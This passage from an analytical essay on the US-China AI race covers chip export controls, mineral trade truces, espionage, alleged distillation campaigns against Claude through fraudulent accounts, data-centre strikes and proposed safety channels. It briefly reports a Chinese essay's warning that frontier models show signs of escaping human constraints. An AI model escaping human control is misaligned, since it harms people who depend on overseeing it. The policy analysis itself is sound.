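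The danger was probably smaller than the order implied. Anthropic says it tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit that had caused alarm. It also says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

The episode's most important lesson for a short race concerns speed. The government brought about a worldwide shutdown within three days of the models' release, far faster than it has ever changed its chip rules, but then took 18 more days to settle the terms for lifting the controls. In a two-week emergency, it would still have been negotiating at the end. The order also mainly affected customers. Some of Anthropic's researchers lost access to the models, but the order did not stop the company from training other models.

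It may also have made developers less willing to reveal their models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that American companies might become wary of revealing their most capable models if a release could provoke government action against them, which would lengthen the detection lag. The Japanese company Sakana AI soon advertised a system that switches between publicly available models, describing it as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

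### China's minerals and the trade truces

In 2023, China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It banned their sale to the United States one day after the American chip rules of 2 December 2024. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the Asia Group also noted new Chinese restrictions on sales to American military users, and thought Beijing was leaving itself room to respond to the incoming president.

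Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and in May Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. Few carmakers held large stocks, so the controls disrupted production within weeks. Chipmakers also use rare earths, mostly inside their machines, but an AI developer that already has its chips would feel the effects of a shortage much later.

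The clearest exchange came that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths that also covered foreign goods containing small amounts of them. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and each side then suspended its new measure for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China also agreed to general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

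China used pressure over minerals to get the United States to give up a new export control, but the older, main ban on advanced chips stayed in place. The truce may have contributed to the easing of restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026, although Nvidia had also lobbied for it.

On 9 November 2026, China extended its expiring trade truce with the United States by two months, AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported. One week later, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access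 to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The rule came into force on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The leaders kept the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on rare earths or technology. China answered the rule with a conditional threat, whereas in 2024 and 2025 it had imposed new controls within ten days. It may only be delaying its response. The truce runs out in January, a few weeks before data centres need licences for their existing Chinese customers, so each government has something to offer the other.

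### Whether controls buy time or harden the race

Anthropic's *2028* makes the fullest recent case that export controls gain time. It argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that the United States would have the most influence over Chinese safety practices if it were far ahead. It also predicts that a computing advantage would compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and increasingly capable models help build their successors.

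Critics reply that each restriction gives other countries a reason to do without American technology. Egan supports controls on China but warns that relying on them too much could alienate allies and encourage a rival supply chain. China has directed close to $100 billion towards such a supply chain through one state fund. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side while China tried to replace American products.

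Anthropic notes that Beijing started its biggest chip programmes years before the 2022 controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The controls have probably still strengthened Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers, but building an advanced chip industry takes many years. If the most dangerous AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, Chinese self-reliance will come too late to matter much, but the critics have the stronger case if it takes until the late 2030s.

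The damage to trust is harder to measure. Two summits went ahead despite new controls, so restrictions have not stopped the governments from talking, but they may make an agreement harder to verify. A company that smuggles chips or rents them through intermediaries has a strong incentive to leave them out of its records, and inspectors trying to count China's computing power would have to find them. Controls also give Beijing reason to expect its position to worsen, and in Fearon's and Powell's theory that expectation makes a preventive attack attractive.

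Whether an embargo makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* safer depends on how much it raises enmity, which nobody has measured. The leader in that model automatically uses its whole lead for safety, which real companies don't do. The three policies that *2028* proposes are closing loopholes, stopping distillation and exporting more American AI, and none of them commits a developer to slow down. Chinese developers are about seven months behind on average, but the longest training delay any American company has announced for safety is Anthropic's six weeks. American companies leave most of their lead over China unused because they are also racing each other, and chip controls on China don't reduce that competition.

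## Espionage, military threats and talks between governments

A thief could copy within hours AI technology that chip controls have protected for years. The public record of such theft is incomplete because companies rarely disclose break-ins and intelligence services almost never disclose successful ones. US prosecutors have convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, and US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a rival's AI project.

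### Theft and break-ins

Linwei Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. Over about a year he took thousands of pages about Google's specialised AI chips and the systems that let thousands of chips train a model together. While still at Google, he founded a start-up in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them.

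The verdict established that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government, as economic espionage requires, but not that Chinese intelligence had recruited him. Google discovered the copying only in December 2023, about nineteen months after it began. Ding took information on how to build and run AI infrastructure. A recipient would have needed years to use it, whereas a model's weights could be used much sooner.

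In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of working from China had sent malicious emails to its employees, without success.

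Domestic competitors also accuse each other of theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. No one alleged the theft of a finished frontier model in any of these cases. That is mildly reassuring, but a competent intelligence service would try to leave no evidence that a court or newspaper could find.

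### Distillation campaigns

A company can distil a rival's model using the model's answers, without access to the rival's files. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

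Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could respond this quickly because it already had the accounts and only had to point them at the new model.

The alleged exchanges are numerous enough to matter for training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 training examples had given much smaller models strong reasoning skills. MiniMax is alleged to have had about 16 times that number of exchanges, and DeepSeek less than a fifth of it. The comparison is rough because some exchanges teach a model far more than others.

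In February, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The advisory also lists the American models that each company targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

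The agencies go well beyond Anthropic's first post by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Being aware of the campaigns is much less than directing them, so on this account they were commercial misconduct that Beijing tolerated rather than operations run by Chinese intelligence services.

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, while the journal Nature was reviewing its paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages,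 which would have included text written by other companies' AI. The agencies now allege that DeepSeek used organised distillation to train both R1 and V3, so one of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete.

China's government replied on the companies' behalf within a day of the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder.

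Anthropic and the agencies both accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique. The dispute is partly about where standard practice becomes theft, a question Fortune (2026) raised in February. The ministry's reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, the most specific part of the accusation. But the records that could prove it belong to American companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also argues for tighter chip controls. After similar American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cited researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations.

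Large-scale copying of answers probably did take place. The stronger claim, that it is the core of Chinese progress, has much less public support.

Three days after the advisory, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported a different allegation. Anthropic said Chinese developers had passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data. If so, some of those customers' sensitive data reached an American company's servers.

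A rival can distill a model only if its developer lets other people use it. A rival that depends on distillation therefore stays behind the leader, and would need theft or spying to gain anything from an internal model. A developer could prevent distillation of its best models by keeping them internal, but this would also hide its progress.

### Sabotage and the bombing of data centres

The best-documented sabotage of AI training was by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed the intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said reports of much greater damage were exaggerated. If one intern could disrupt training, an intelligence service that recruited an employee probably could too.

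The lack of a public case of sabotage by a state is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so sabotage could go unnoticed, and a developer that found signs of it might keep them secret to protect its reputation or its investigation.

Data centres have already come under open military attack. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* dates Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Intercept (2026) puts them three days into the war and calls them the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes disrupted apps and banking, and Amazon urged customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. According to Georgia Tech, a missile that was apparently American or Israeli hit a data centre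 of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April.

AI development does not seem to have motivated any of these strikes. Iran presented the attacks on Amazon as retaliation for the bombing of its own territory. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) says Gulf data centres support AI projects as well as finance and communications, so the strikes may have interrupted some AI work. But these were general cloud facilities rather than frontier training centres, which can hold more than 100,000 AI chips in one cluster, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

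The strikes showed how exposed data centres are. Axios describes them as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Amazon's customers could move to data centres in other countries, but a developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips might be unable to rent another. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's case for resilience. The strikes are much weaker evidence of whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres, because Iran was already at war and its targets were in two small countries without nuclear weapons.

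### The *Superpowers and AGI* report

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes up the possibility of an American attempt to stop a Chinese AI project. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published it on 27 August. He does not predict when artificial general intelligence will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and examines what the two governments would have to decide in four phases:

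1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. Red lines for deterrence by sabotage have the same problem. A government that planned to act when its rival was "on the cusp" might learn only months later that the rival had passed that point.

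Stokes recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and a better way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models.

He also doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself. A country would have to put it to specific, valuable uses at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. He traces five ways AGI could shift power, each with limits: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political upheaval. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

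Press accounts sounded more warlike than the report's summary, which mentions intervention but not bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, led with attacks on Chinese data centres. In the passages Wilkins quotes, Stokes does write that a country left behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". He added that bombing would cross a threshold never before crossed in US-China relations.

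At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He was therefore asking officials to plan for strikes, possibly including preventive ones, but did not say it was time to carry one out.

Critics thought the planning itself was dangerous. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, acknowledged that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argued that open discussion of such strikes still creates hostility and that technological competition is no reason for war.

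Stokes's doubts that AGI would lead to dominance weaken the case for a strike. In the invented example of a government with two weeks to decide, domination by the leader counted as a loss of 100, and the warning was 30% likely to be true. The expected loss was 25 for an immediate strike and 30 for doing nothing. If AGI had only an even chance of leading to domination, the expected loss from a real breakthrough would fall to 50. The expected loss would then be 17.5 for the strike and 15 for doing nothing.

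An exercise could still be worth holding, because it might reveal that the United States could not identify the right target or recognise the right moment to strike. It would be most useful to a president if it produced reasons against a strike as well as options for one. However, Chinese officials who read that Washington is rehearsing an attack would have more reason to hide their most advanced work.

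The advice on theft has practical limits. Stokes acknowledged that for decades the United States has not organised its intelligence services to gather technological secrets. The country would also not need to steal a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, although a Chinese developer that reached AGI first might well stop publishing its weights. Stokes defends stealing by citing China's alleged theft of American technology, but an American theft would lend support to Beijing's complaint about double standards.

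### What governments and companies have promised

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Under President Biden, the two governments had held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

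Stokes expected little more from the next round of talks, planned for September in Washington. He said the best case was that both sides would call them constructive. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, BigGo Finance reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. That phrase alone does not specify inspections, limits on training or a duty to report accidents.

The table compares the May instruction with three later documents.

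| Statement or agreement | Who made it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi meeting, May 2026 | The US and Chinese presidents | Set up a channel for more talks |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | AI companies and President Trump | Nothing by law; six companies have since agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines |
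| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal | Nothing |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a domestic arrangement. Its title is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord doesn't restrain Chinese developers or limit how fast anyone trains models. Its main value for rivals may come from the auditors. If the auditors see unreleased models and can report on them, rivals might be able to check a promise to slow down.

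The Paris Call covers more countries, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. A warning from one of these companies could therefore reach France or Canada under the Call, but nobody has promised to pass it to Beijing or to act on it.

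The Qiushi essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) is evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to say about AI risk. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has also argued that AI safety belongs in high-level talks with the United States because the worst risks cross borders.

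Two governments will pause out of self-interest only if each fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. The essay shows that the fear of losing control is now respectable in Beijing, but it does not show that Xi shares it or would give up anything because of it. Senior American officials have stressed the fear of losing the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Chen and Li, said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

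### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology without helping each other's weapons programmes. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. The United States had a selfish reason to share them, since an unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war.

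Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint work on AI safety would make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. Much safety research carries at least one of these risks. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model safer but also makes it more useful.

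Of the four areas the researchers assess, they find verification methods and common protocols the easiest to share. A technique that proves how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model. A partner might secretly build in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance, so the researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find weaknesses. Protocols mostly consist of what all sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold, or standards for protecting model weights, without disclosing their own security measures.

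Shared infrastructure and joint testing are harder. Software built for safety experiments can often speed up other AI research too. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a country's power grid may draw on government secrets. Even allies can find testing difficult. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

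The researchers' judgements concern cooperation on research. Using the results is riskier. American and Chinese engineers could design an inspection method together on test equipment that contains no secrets, but using it in a working data centre would bring back the spying problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty as one solution. Its members let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Despite the treaty's good technical design, the United States and Russia left it after relations deteriorated.

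American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Joint trials of verification methods could draw on these contacts. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

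### Channels that could work within days

Allied governments can quickly issue a joint warning. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios. They urged company boards to strengthen their cyber defences, which is useful advice but would not settle a dispute with China.

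The American and Chinese governments can already reach each other within hours if both are willing to talk. In 1998 they agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders, and in 2008 they agreed to set up one between their defence ministries. But China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It had suspended several military contacts in August 2022 over Taiwan, and it restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

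In an AI emergency, the two governments would also need a way to check what they tell each other. If Washington suspected that a Chinese developer had begun an intelligence explosion, it could ask Xi by phone, and he could deny it the same day. Neither side has a tested method for checking such a denial, an agreed list of what the other may inspect, or a team of specialists already approved by both. Since 1988, the United States and Russia have had centres staffed around the clock to exchange notices about missile launches and other military activity. The channel that Trump and Xi ordered in May could do similar work for AI, but only if officials agree on the questions, experts and evidence in advance.
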